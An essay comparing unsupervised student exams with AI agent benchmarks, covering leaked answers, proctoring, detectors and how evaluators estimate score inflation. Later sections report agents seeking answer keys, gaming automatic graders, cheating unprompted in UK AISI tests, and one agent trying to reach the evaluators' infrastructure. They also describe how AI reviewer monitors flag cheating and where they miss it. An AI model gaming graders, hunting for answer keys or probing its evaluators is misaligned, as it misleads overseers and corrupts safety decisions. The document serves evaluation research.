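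According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), looking things up is part of the ability being tested on the live web. That is a good reason to let agents read source articles in a test of web research, but not the answer key. Likewise, a student in an open-book exam may read the chapter a question is based on, but not the marking notes. Evaluators should decide which sources count as leaks before they see any scores, since a later decision could favour an agent they want to do well.

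### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it does not stop | Cost to openness and replication |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | Copies that omit the marker | Almost none |
| Registration before download | Copies that registered users post elsewhere | A small delay for researchers |
| Blocked sites | Copies on sites missing from the list | Agents lose legitimate pages, and results depend on the list |
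| Private questions | Exposure to the companies that run the models and search tools | Outsiders cannot check the questions or repeat the test |
| Fresh questions | Leaks after publication | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |

A marker string, also called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's developer puts in every file. AI companies can search their training data for it and remove the files that contain it. This works only if the companies filter their data and every copy keeps the marker. Han and colleagues found copies of GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* with the marker removed. The marker also has no effect on a search agent unless the search tool filters for it.

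Both benchmarks already required users to register on Hugging Face, but the leaks came from other people's unrestricted copies. Han and colleagues asked for some of those copies to be removed or restricted. This protects the benchmark but makes their study harder to repeat. They recommend using several filters together, since each will miss some leaks, and publishing the filters with the scores.

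Blocking sites takes little effort and lets a benchmark stay public. Pang and colleagues block known hosts and any address that includes a benchmark's name, and they filter queries and search results in the same way. A broad block can also remove software documentation an agent needs, since sites such as GitHub host it alongside copied answers. *BioStudyBench* blocks more precisely by giving each task its own list of addresses for the paper it is based on. Frozen document collections replace the live web altogether.

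Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets or automatically generated questions. Private questions protect strongly against copying, but outsiders have to trust the evaluator that the questions are sound. Readers can spot mistakes in public benchmarks, but publishing a correction can also expose the answer. In one transcript that Pang and colleagues describe, the leak was a public report correcting an answer in BrowseComp. A developer could publish a sample of the questions and let independent reviewers inspect the rest, though this would not let everyone repeat the test.

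Fresh questions about recent facts, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, are the only remedy in the table that prevents training leaks even when the questions are public. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites work arguing that such questions are the only lasting solution. But agents can still look up recent material if it is already online. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) uses 100 recent Wikipedia articles as models for agents to match. Agents were told not to use the article they were trying to match, yet up to 34% of an agent's statements cited it directly.

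Fresh questions also make progress hard to track. Some questions, called anchors, have to be repeated to link one round's scores to the next, and repeating them exposes them. The best compromise is probably to keep the anchors private, publish the other questions after each round, and replace any anchor that suddenly becomes easier.

### From one classroom to every agent

Item exposure carries over strongly from students to agents because it depends on the question and the available sources, not on human psychology. Agents sometimes even find answers in the same places students do. In one transcript that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent dropped its own reasoning after finding the answer on Chegg.

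A student usually has to decide to cheat, whereas an agent may retrieve a leaked answer in an ordinary search. Some agents look for the answer key deliberately, as several transcripts in *Glasseek* show. The score is equally misleading whether or not the agent meant to find the answer, but intent matters for deciding how to prevent leaks.

Scale makes the problem worse for agents. Many of the exam questions on Chegg were low-quality photographs, which software had trouble reading in 2021, while copied benchmarks are often text files with the answers labelled. Testing can also create new leaks, because later agents may find answers in the transcripts that researchers publish so that others can check their results.

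Benchmarks also lack the protection that testing organisations get from large question pools. Evaluators typically give every agent the same questions, often for years, so the exposure rate is 100%. They could instead draw a random sample from a private pool for each round of testing, but scores would be less precise. For an agent that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is 1.4 points with all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and 2.9 points with a sample of 300. Han and colleagues found a leak that raised scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* by about half a point, which is less than the uncertainty that a sample of 300 would add.

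## How much unsupervised testing distorts scores and rankings

Whether a half-point inflation matters depends on how people use the score. Access to answers can raise scores, change how test takers rank, or both. The invented example below shows four candidates' scores on a supervised exam. The other two columns show their scores on an equivalent exam at home, first if everyone regains half the marks they missed, and then if only D cheats and gets every answer.

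| Candidate | Supervised | Everyone regains half | Only D cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| **Average** | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| **Rank correlation with supervised scores** | | 1 | −0.2 |

When everyone regains half, the average rises more but the order stays the same. An employer who wants the best candidate still picks A. A licensing board with a pass mark of 60 would pass all four, although only A and B reached 60 under supervision.

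### How much scores rise

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 109 comparisons from 49 studies with 100,434 participants. On average, scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without a proctor (95% interval 0.10 to 0.31). The difference was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find online, which suggests that people were looking up answers.

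If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.20 standard deviations moves a median test taker only from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The number of people who reach a high cut-off grows by a larger proportion. If 10% reach the cut-off under supervision, 14% would reach it after the rise. If 1% do, about 1.7% would after the rise.

Studies differ widely on how much unsupervised testing changes scores. *Learning to Cheat* (Chen, Azad and colleagues, 2020) reviews research in which scores without a proctor ranged from slightly lower than proctored scores to 37.5 percentage points higher, the latter on a set of engineering quizzes.

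Two later studies found no general rise. In *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, Norrøne and Nordmo (2025) analysed 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces who took one set of ability tests at home and two under supervision. The home scores were not inflated, and they agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other. The home test was adaptive, so candidates could not pass on a fixed list of answers. Any candidates who knew that supervised tests would follow also had less to gain from cheating.

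Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, tested 226 people and found no overall effect of webcam supervision on scores. Unsupervised participants did slightly better on memory tasks, where writing things down helps, but not on reasoning tasks. Everyone received the same payment whatever their score, so the study provides little evidence about tests on which people have a reason to cheat.

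### Two readings of almost the same correlation

In a 2018 preprint of their meta-analysis, Steger and colleagues also examined whether test takers ranked differently when unsupervised. Only five studies, with 1,280 participants, had the necessary data. The correlation between supervised and unsupervised scores was .58 (95% interval .38 to .78), which they described as "considerable rank order changes".

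Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, found a correlation of .59 between students' scores on supervised in-person exams and unsupervised online exams, and concluded that the two gave "strikingly similar assessments". The 2,010 students, in 18 courses at a large university in the American Midwest, switched from in-person to online exams when the pandemic closed the campus in spring 2020. The correlation was calculated within each course and the results were then combined. It was positive in all 18 courses and did not vary significantly with the type of question, the subject or the level of the course.

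Scores on two exams never correlate perfectly, because students have good and bad days and the exams cover different topics. Chan and Ahn therefore obtained scores for nine of the courses from terms when every exam was in person. Scores from the first and second halves of those terms had a correlation of .74.

The table's last column converts each correlation into the chance that both tests rank two randomly chosen people in the same order, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

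| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised and unsupervised ability tests (Steger and colleagues) | .58 | 70% |
| In-person and online exams, 18 courses (Chan and Ahn) | .59 | 70% |
| In-person and online exams, the nine courses with comparison data | .63 | 72% |
| Two halves of an in-person term, the same nine courses | .74 | 77% |
| Two unrelated tests | 0 | 50% |

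The online exams were clearly informative, since unrelated tests would agree on only half of all pairs. But they seem to have ranked students less consistently than in-person exams did. The difference between .63 and .74 was not statistically significant, though nine courses are too few to establish that the two kinds of exam are equally good.

The correlation of .58 for ability tests has no such comparison from the same people, but *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough one. In its analysis of 205 studies, the scores of people tested at age 20 and again five years later correlated at .76. Switching between supervised and unsupervised tests may therefore change people's ranking more than five years usually do, although the interval around .58 is wide enough to include .76.

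The correlations of .58 and .59 don't show what caused the disagreement. Cheating by some students would lower a correlation, but so would interruptions at home. The students in Chan and Ahn's study were also coping with a pandemic and a sudden change in teaching.

### Whether the students cheated

Chan and Ahn also argued that cheating had done little to raise online scores. The argument relies on three assumptions:

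1. Cheating raises a student's score.
2. Students cheat more in unsupervised online exams than in supervised exams in person.
3. The worse students have done in person, the more likely they are to cheat online.

If all three hold, the weakest students should gain the most from online exams, and their in-person scores should predict their online scores poorly. On a graph of online against in-person scores, the line would be flatter among weak students than among strong ones. Chan and Ahn found a straight line, and allowing it to curve did not improve the fit. They concluded that either few students had cheated or, more likely, cheating had not helped. They suggested that students who have neglected a course don't know it well enough to make good use of a textbook or a search engine.

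The straight line rules out only one pattern of cheating. The line can stay straight if strong and weak students cheat equally often. It also stays straight if cheating gives everyone half the marks they would otherwise have missed, even though D gains 40 marks and A only 10. Chan and Ahn acknowledged that their data were consistent with nearly everyone cheating.

Chan and Ahn's supplementary data showed that scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher online, or 0.7 on multiple-choice questions. They proposed causes other than cheating, such as lower anxiety at home and greater use of multiple-choice questions. In *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, Newton (2023) doubted that lower anxiety could have so large an effect, noted that they gave no evidence about the questions, and considered cheating the simplest explanation. He cited his review of surveys, in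 which roughly a quarter of students admitted cheating in online exams and the share doubled during lockdown. He added that such surveys usually underestimate cheating.

In *Reply to Newton* (2023), Chan and Ahn gave more evidence for other causes of the roughly 5% rise in exam scores. Five courses had switched partly or wholly to multiple-choice questions, two had officially allowed notes, and eight had given students a longer period in which to take the exam. These changes could explain much of the rise, but Chan and Ahn did not estimate how much. Their main reply was that the average matters less than the correlation, because an instructor can correct inflated scores by moving the grade boundaries or setting harder questions. They would worry only if nearly all students scored about equally high, for example around 90%.

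Newton has the stronger argument about the level of scores, since cheating remains a plausible cause of at least part of the rise. Chan and Ahn are right that a rise alone does not make an exam uninformative. But their solution, moving the grade boundaries, requires an instructor to know how large the inflation is, and it cannot restore a ranking once many students have the same score.

### When everyone scores near the maximum

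The exams in Chan and Ahn's study took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Chan and Ahn accepted that such tools might make cheating more common, but thought it was too early to say how the tools would affect online exams.

*'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students at Brown University a take-home midterm on which they were not supposed to consult anything. The average was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, although he had made the exam harder than usual. Forty students scored 100, so the other 46 must have averaged about 92.5. The 40 perfect scores produce 780 tied pairs, or 21% of all the pairs in the class, and most of the other pairs must have differed by only a few marks.

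Serrano's graders gave ChatGPT the questions and got an unnecessarily complicated proof, which also appeared in dozens of students' answers. He then held the final exam in person. Only 59 students took it, and the average was 48. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, three students who had scored 100 on the midterm scored zero on the final.

The drop from 96 to 48 overstates how much cheating raised midterm scores, because the final was a different exam and had the lowest scores in the course's history. The shared proof is better evidence that many students used AI.

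Chan and Ahn suggested that cheating might not help because weak students could not make use of the material they found. This may still be true in some exams. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports an experiment in a graduate statistics course in which access to AI was associated with higher scores only among students who had prepared adequately. But a student can copy a complete proof without understanding it. Where AI can answer the whole question, the weakest students have the most to gain, and scores bunch together near the maximum.

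### An advantage that grew during one term

Most of Chan and Ahn's students had little experience of online exams, which Chan and Ahn suggested might have made them less motivated to cheat than later students would be. Chen and colleagues measured how the advantage students gained from unsupervised exams changed as they got used to them.

The study covered an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2019. The course had five exams in a supervised computer lab and four short ones that students could take anywhere, each a week before a supervised exam. Every student got a different random selection of questions, and about 70% of the questions appeared in both settings. The analysis covers 510 students and 128,136 scored answers.

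Students scored 3.3 percentage points higher without supervision on average, but the average hides a steady increase.

| Unsupervised exam | Average advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 points |
| 2 | about 3 points |
| 3 | about 6 points |
| 4 | about 7 points |

By the fourth exam, the advantage was worth about two-thirds of a letter grade, even though each unsupervised exam counted for only 2% of the course. The advantage grew despite an honour pledge that students had to answer as the first question of every unsupervised exam. Because the whole class was given the pledge, there was no comparison group to show whether the advantage would have grown faster without it.

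Chen and colleagues think students were learning to cheat. Students did 39% less practice for the last unsupervised exam than for the first, while their practice for supervised exams stayed fairly constant. The advantage was also largest on programming questions. These carried the most marks, were the hardest and had the fewest versions, so a shared list of answers would help most there. Students may also feel more comfortable at home, but it isn't clear why that benefit would grow from nothing to seven points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence of cheating.

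### How the model separates the effect of the setting

Comparing average marks would not have been enough, because different students answered different questions. Chen and colleagues extended the Rasch model with a term for the setting:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty + advantage × unsupervised)))

Here "unsupervised" is 1 for answers from unsupervised exams and 0 for answers from supervised ones. The model estimates each student's ability, each question's difficulty and the advantage of unsupervised testing together. This works because the same students and many of the same questions appear in both settings. If a question seems easier without supervision after the model adjusts for the abilities of the students who answered it, the difference counts toward the estimated advantage.

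Chen and colleagues converted the advantage from the Rasch scale into marks by predicting every student's score on every question in both settings and averaging the differences. The same advantage raises some students' chances of success more than others'. For instance, an advantage of 0.25 raises a 50% chance by 6 percentage points, an 82% chance by 3 and a 95% chance by 1.

To measure change over time, they fitted a second version with a separate advantage for each student on each unsupervised exam. The whole distribution of advantages moved upwards, with no distinct group of cheaters, and some students had advantages of more than 20 points. Some of these extreme figures are probably luck, because with 25 questions, the score of a student who normally gets 80% right has a standard error of 8 points.

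The model also treats each student's ability as constant for the whole term. If students improved during the course, some of their learning could appear as a growing advantage from unsupervised testing. The supervised exam a week after each unsupervised one limits this problem, because later questions also have supervised answers for comparison.

### Fitting the model to agents

Evaluators can use the same equation for agents. The student becomes an agent, the question becomes a task, and the setting becomes a choice between an environment where leaked answers may be accessible and one where the evaluator has removed them. A study might work as follows:

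1. The evaluator runs every agent several times on the same tasks in both environments, with the same scaffold, budget and instructions.
2. The model estimates each task's difficulty, each agent's ability and a separate advantage for each agent.
3. The evaluator converts each advantage into percentage points.
4. The evaluator looks for tasks on which an agent succeeded much more often in the open environment than the model predicts, and reads those transcripts.

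The assumption that ability stays constant during a test fits agents better than students, because a model with fixed parameters and no stored notes has the same ability from start to finish. If such a model's advantage grows over several months, the likely cause is new material online, not practice. If the advantage grows between successive models, the newer model might be better at searching, more likely to use leaked answers, or both.

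The advantage also includes the effect of any legitimate pages that the evaluator blocked. It is an average over tasks, but a leak usually makes a large difference to a few tasks and none to the rest. The last step of the procedure is meant to find those few tasks.

### Anthropic's corrected scores

Some leaks change a total score only slightly, as one published correction illustrates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes revised BrowseComp scores. Anthropic revised them after improving its method of detecting answers that came from unintended solutions, which found cases the old method had missed. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

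| Model and setup | Original | Corrected | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Removed the leaks and reran; 8 still correct |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked all as wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Removed the leaks and reran; 5 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked all as wrong |

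For Opus with several agents, the correction lowered the score by three answers out of 1,266, or 0.24 points, which is about a quarter of the score's standard error. The two models stayed in the same order, with Opus slightly further ahead.

Rerunning the questions is more informative than marking the flagged answers wrong, since an agent might have solved them without the leak. The reruns still need to be compared with the agent's overall success rate, because an agent does not get every question right twice. At Opus's overall rate, three or more failures in 11 attempts would happen by chance about one time in six, so its result is weak evidence that the flagged answers depended on leaks. At Sonnet's rate, six or more failures would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Either Sonnet depended more on the leaks, or its flagged questions were unusually hard.

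These corrections cover only cases that the earlier method missed, so they do not measure the full effect of leaks on the two models. Pang and colleagues found much larger losses on BrowseComp for some other agents.

### When a stable ranking is not enough

A developer choosing between Opus and Sonnet can rely on their ranking, and correcting the scores makes no difference to that choice. Other decisions depend on the score itself. For example, a company may want an agent for its accounts only if it gets 95% of entries right. An agent that gets 90% right would not meet that requirement, even if it were the best available.

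AI developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger precautions. Each model is checked against the threshold separately. Suppose a developer requires more security for any model that completes 50% of a set of tasks, and three models score 40%, 44% and 48% in a controlled environment. If leaks add five points to each score, the order is unchanged, but the best model now appears to cross the threshold. The developer might take expensive precautions it doesn't need. If the test measured reliability instead, the same five points could lead the developer to release a model that wasn't ready.

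Moving the grade boundaries, as Chan and Ahn suggest, does not solve this problem. An instructor can grade students relative to one another, but a threshold for dangerous capabilities must mean the same thing whatever other models score. An evaluator would have to measure the inflation before subtracting it, and an old measurement may not be valid for a new agent. In the programming course, a correction based on the first unsupervised exam would have been about seven points too small by the fourth.

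Small errors matter most when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which the company could easily rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. It therefore based its decision mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its employees. Anthropic would still have needed judgement with more accurate scores, but when a benchmark decides the result, an error of half a point can change it.

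A small average effect can also hide a few cases that matter. Norrøne and Nordmo found suspiciously high home scores for less than 1% of their candidates, at most five people. Those scores hardly affect the average, but they matter to an organisation about to hire one of those people based on the test.

For agents, a leaked answer to a single task may matter most. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, including five that no earlier model has completed. A new agent completes three of those five, each time with a leaked answer. This adds only 0.3 points to its total score but raises the success rate on those five tasks from 0% to 60%, and the evaluator might announce a new capability that the agent doesn't have. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do something at all should check each of these successes and rerun the task with the leak removed, however little it affects the total.

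## Enforcing the rules: instructions, restricted access and detection

Examiners can respond to inflated scores by telling candidates the rules, restricting what they can use, or trying to detect cheating. All have drawbacks, and some can make the scores less valid.

### Cheating as a validity problem

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, think cheating mainly harms validity, because the university certifies abilities that the graduate may not have. They find the two usual objections to cheating weak. The first, that cheating is unfair, assumes that students are competing, but if a university marks everyone against a fixed standard, one student's false grade does not lower another's. The second is that cheats learn less, but hobbies and part-time jobs also take time from learning, and universities don't punish students for those.

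Dawson and colleagues argue that a marker who learns that someone else wrote a student's essay should give no credit for it, because the essay is not evidence of what the student can do. They regard withholding credit as assessment rather than punishment. They also place some responsibility on universities, which should not set rules that students will probably break, because markers will interpret the work as if everyone had obeyed them.

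Measures against cheating can damage validity too. Remote proctoring may exclude some students. An AI detector may identify some offenders but make markers too confident that everyone else worked alone. A strict rule against discussing an assignment may prevent copying, but it also stops students from learning from each other and asking for feedback. Universities should weigh these harms against the benefits, but Dawson and colleagues point out that researchers have no accepted way to assess how well anti-cheating measures work.

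Their reply to the unfairness argument does not cover tests that rank people. If law schools use a test to choose among applicants, one applicant's false score can deprive another of a place. Comparisons of AI models are also competitive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, warns in its *Background* that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely.

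### Discursive and structural measures

In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) distinguish between discursive and structural changes to assessment. A discursive change only tells students what to do and leaves the task as it was, so it depends on students complying. A structural change alters the task or its conditions and works whether or not students follow instructions. In an article for the South African site Stuff (2025), they give an example of each. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive. Replacing the essay with a series of writing tasks in class, where a teacher can observe their progress, is structural.

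Many universities have "traffic light" schemes that label each assignment according to how much AI students may use. Corbin and colleagues say these schemes create an "enforcement illusion" because they use the language of road traffic but lack its means of enforcement. The schemes rely on students knowing what a label means for their own work and complying even when they could gain by breaking the rules, and on the university being able to tell whether they complied.

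Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, accepts the distinction but thinks the argument is overstated. He has run a large postgraduate programme and says that observing students' progress is extremely hard when there are many of them. Large courses have to do it through digital platforms, which weakens the security that observation was supposed to provide. He also defends clear instructions. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, instructions help them do both, and clear rules let a university investigate misconduct more precisely.

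Carrigan's defence is convincing but limited. Instructions may well reduce the number of students who cheat, but a marker can't tell from them whether a particular student complied.

The University of Sydney's "two-lane" policy, which Liu helped to set out in 2023, takes a structural approach across the whole university. The university describes lane 1 as secure assessments, supervised in person, where teachers can prohibit AI or control its use. It describes lane 2 as open assessments, which students complete unsupervised, with any helpful resources, to get feedback on their learning. Corbin and colleagues add that relabelling an old assignment as "open" achieves little unless the task changes too.

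The policy is expensive. In slides responding to teachers who want every assessment in lane 1, the University of Sydney acknowledges that secure assessments cost more and take more work, and advises using them at meaningful points in a degree. Reform is also slow. UNSW plans to assess every learning outcome securely by the end of 2026, but it is phasing in parts of its new policy during 2027 and 2028 to give staff time to redesign courses.

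### Honour codes and reminders

An honour code asks students to promise not to cheat. Dawson and colleagues cite strong evidence that honour codes are associated with less cheating, but the reductions are very small. They know of no published evidence that the training modules many universities use to teach academic integrity have reduced cheating.

A reminder just before an exam may do more. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* describes a randomised study of university students in China by Zhao and colleagues (2024), in which reminders about integrity significantly reduced cheating both with and without a proctor. Surprisingly, students cheated more often when a proctor was present. But the effect of reminders may not last. In the Illinois programming course, the advantage students gained from unsupervised exams kept growing even though each exam began with an honour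 pledge.

Princeton University relied on its honour code from 1893 until 2026. Students took in-class exams without proctors and had to report any cheating they saw. Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* reports that about 30% of final-year students admitted to cheating, though this figure does not show how often they cheated.

*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that AI had made cheating easier and small devices had made it harder for other students to notice. AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code* adds that students feared being ostracized or having their personal details published online if they reported someone. The code had relied on a promise and on supervision by classmates. When classmates could not see cheating or were afraid to report it, the code depended almost entirely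 on the promise.

Stanford University had a similar system. A co-chair of the group that reviewed it said that expecting students to report each other was creating "an unsustainable moral burden" (Stanford, *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy*, 2026).

### Webcams and lockdown browsers

Proctoring can prevent cheating, deter it or detect it. A proctor who collects phones at the door prevents some kinds of cheating, whatever the candidates intend. A webcam at home mainly deters and detects, but Dawson and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating effectively, and they cited emerging evidence that it does not.

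The 2025 webcam experiment gives some idea of what a camera can catch. Among people who had agreed to be filmed, the researchers randomly assigned 74 to a recorded test and 75 to an unrecorded one. Another 77, who had refused filming, formed a third group. Two reviewers divided the recordings between them and watched most of the footage at eight times normal speed, without sound. They found three clear cases of cheating, or 4% of the people recorded. These people had photographed the screen, written notes or used a phone to solve tasks. One person's phone was visible only when they briefly raised it above the desk.

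The researchers recorded only 74 people, so the true rate in similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. All 74 knew about the camera, so the observed rate does not show how many would have cheated without it. The researchers also did not record the screens, so they could have missed anyone who opened another window.

A difference in education also weakens the comparison of scores. Although recording was assigned at random, 46% of the recorded group had a university degree, compared with 21% of the unrecorded group. This could have hidden a benefit from cheating in the unrecorded group, but the overall result did not change when the researchers allowed for education and employment.

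An earlier webcam experiment by Karim and colleagues (2014), which the same article reviews, randomly assigned 295 people to recorded or unrecorded tests. Those without a camera cheated more, but they scored higher only on questions whose answers they could search for. Cameras are therefore most useful for the questions that are easiest to look up, and examiners can reduce the need for cameras by replacing those questions.

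A lockdown browser restricts only the device it runs on, which may be why it closed only part of the gap in the Salisbury accounting quiz.

### False accusations by detectors

AI detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text. Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations when few students have cheated. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of the essays written by AI and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the results for 10,000 essays.

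| Essays written by AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, more than a third of the accused students are innocent. A lecturer usually cannot tell which ones, because a detector's score does not show how the student wrote the essay. The detector also misses 200 AI-written essays in the first case, and markers may wrongly treat these as cleared, which is the false confidence that Dawson and colleagues warn about.

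Curtin University in Australia disabled the AI detector in its text-checking software, Turnitin, from January 2026 and does not permit other companies' detectors. It advises teachers not to prohibit AI in unsupervised work because it cannot reliably detect AI use there. Teachers can still prohibit it in supervised assessments.

### The return to supervised exams

Several universities and professional bodies decided in 2025 and 2026 to supervise more exams in person. They include the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, an admission test for law schools, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide. According to The Accountant, the ACCA concluded that online exams had become harder to supervise.

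| Organisation | Earlier arrangement | New arrangement | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA | Centres, or at home with remote proctoring | Centres, except in countries without one | March 2026 |
| Princeton | Honour code, no proctors | Proctors at all in-class exams | July 2026 |
| LSAC | Centres, or at home with remote proctoring | Centres for almost everyone | August 2026 |
| Stanford | Honour code, proctoring only in a pilot since 2024 | Instructors may use proctors | September 2026 |
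| Sydney | Some supervised exams online | Supervised assessments in person | 2027 |

ACCA, LSAC and the University of Sydney already supervised candidates at home, so they are replacing one kind of proctoring with another. ACCA gives the security of remote exams as its reason, and LSAC calls testing in centres an important further deterrent. Sydney describes its change as part of its response to generative AI.

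LSAC also had some evidence from its own tests. Tipping the Scales' *Remote LSAT Ending Due to Cheating Concerns* reports that the 40% of candidates who took the test remotely accounted for most "score holds", which are delays while LSAC investigates a result. Remote candidates were therefore more than 1.5 times as likely as those in a centre to have a score held. This doesn't prove that remote candidates cheated more, because LSAC also holds scores over technical anomalies, which may be more common at home.

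In-person supervision also creates practical problems. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports that one ACCA student faced a 280-mile round trip and that Northern Ireland had only one centre. At Stanford, teachers worried about finding large enough rooms and accommodating students who need special arrangements. The faculty vote there was unanimous, and at Princeton only one person voted against the change. Princeton's students were more divided, with 50.1% of the 806 surveyed favouring proctoring and 44.9% opposing it.

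None of these decisions requires a closed-book exam, but if candidates may use a textbook or an approved website, the proctor has to enforce the limits.

### What the US and UK institutes found

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe CAISI's search for cheating in its past tests of agents. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluation is meant to measure and how it was implemented. Like the argument by Dawson and colleagues, this definition concerns damage to validity and does not require intent to cheat.

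They divide cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, an agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, either from the internet or from material the evaluator accidentally left in the test environment. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent succeeded by cheating.

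| Benchmark | Category | Runs with successful cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Solution contamination | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | at least 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Grader gaming | at least 4.8% |

CAISI tested different models on different benchmarks, so its rates can't be used to tell which benchmark is easiest to cheat on. Averaging across models can also hide a larger effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five cases of successful grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. The average rate across the five models tested was 0.2%, but o4-mini gamed the grader on five of 498 tasks, which added 1 percentage point to its score.

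Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured attempts in its cybersecurity tests, which ask agents to find a hidden string of characters within stated limits. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that aims at a shortcut the task should not permit. The term does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive.

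Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its 95% interval is about 11% to 17%, which includes the rates of the other two OpenAI models.

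AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thinks that training methods matter a lot. CAISI cites an experiment that seems to conflict with the finding about capability. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The results may differ because AISI compared only five models from two companies, or because agents behave differently when a task has no legitimate solution.

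AISI saw an extreme example of this in a task it had accidentally made impossible. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside and set off a security alert. High cheating rates on impossible tasks are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are poor estimates of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

### How model-based transcript review works

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how it used other AI models to search them:

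1. The evaluators write a rubric for each benchmark, with examples of behaviour that counts as cheating and behaviour that does not.
2. The software gives the rubric and the transcript to several reviewer models, together with the task's original score and its intended solution.
3. Each reviewer model lists any suspected cheating, with its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
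4. The software averages the reviewers' confidence and flags cases that average at least 5.
5. People check the cases in which cheating appears to have produced a successful result.

If three reviewers score a case 8, 6 and 3, the average is 5.7, and the software flags it. If they score it 7, 4 and 3, the average is 4.7, and the case does not count as a detection even if the first reviewer was right.

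CAISI's rates are lower bounds because human checks remove false accusations from the count but cannot add cases that the reviewers missed. If the reviewers found 80% of the successful cheating on CVE-Bench, the true rate would be 4.8%/0.8 = 6.0%. AISI's figures are lower bounds for the same reason, although its monitor counts attempts.

Human checks matter because successful cheating is rare. If 30 of 10,000 runs involve it and the reviewers are as accurate as the invented essay detector, they would correctly flag 27 runs and wrongly flag about 100. Someone who checks a flagged transcript can usually see which page the agent opened or which file it changed, whereas a lecturer with a flagged essay has no such record.

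CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating. CAISI also found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers and remove false alarms later, to avoid missing whole types of cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later paper, written with AISI and other evaluators, on building and validating such review tools.

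AISI also has people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but acknowledges that evaluators cannot count what they have missed. It expects review to become harder if more capable models cheat less visibly, or if rapid releases leave evaluators less time. AISI reports that cheating has already significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another evaluator.

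### Broken rules and ambiguous rules

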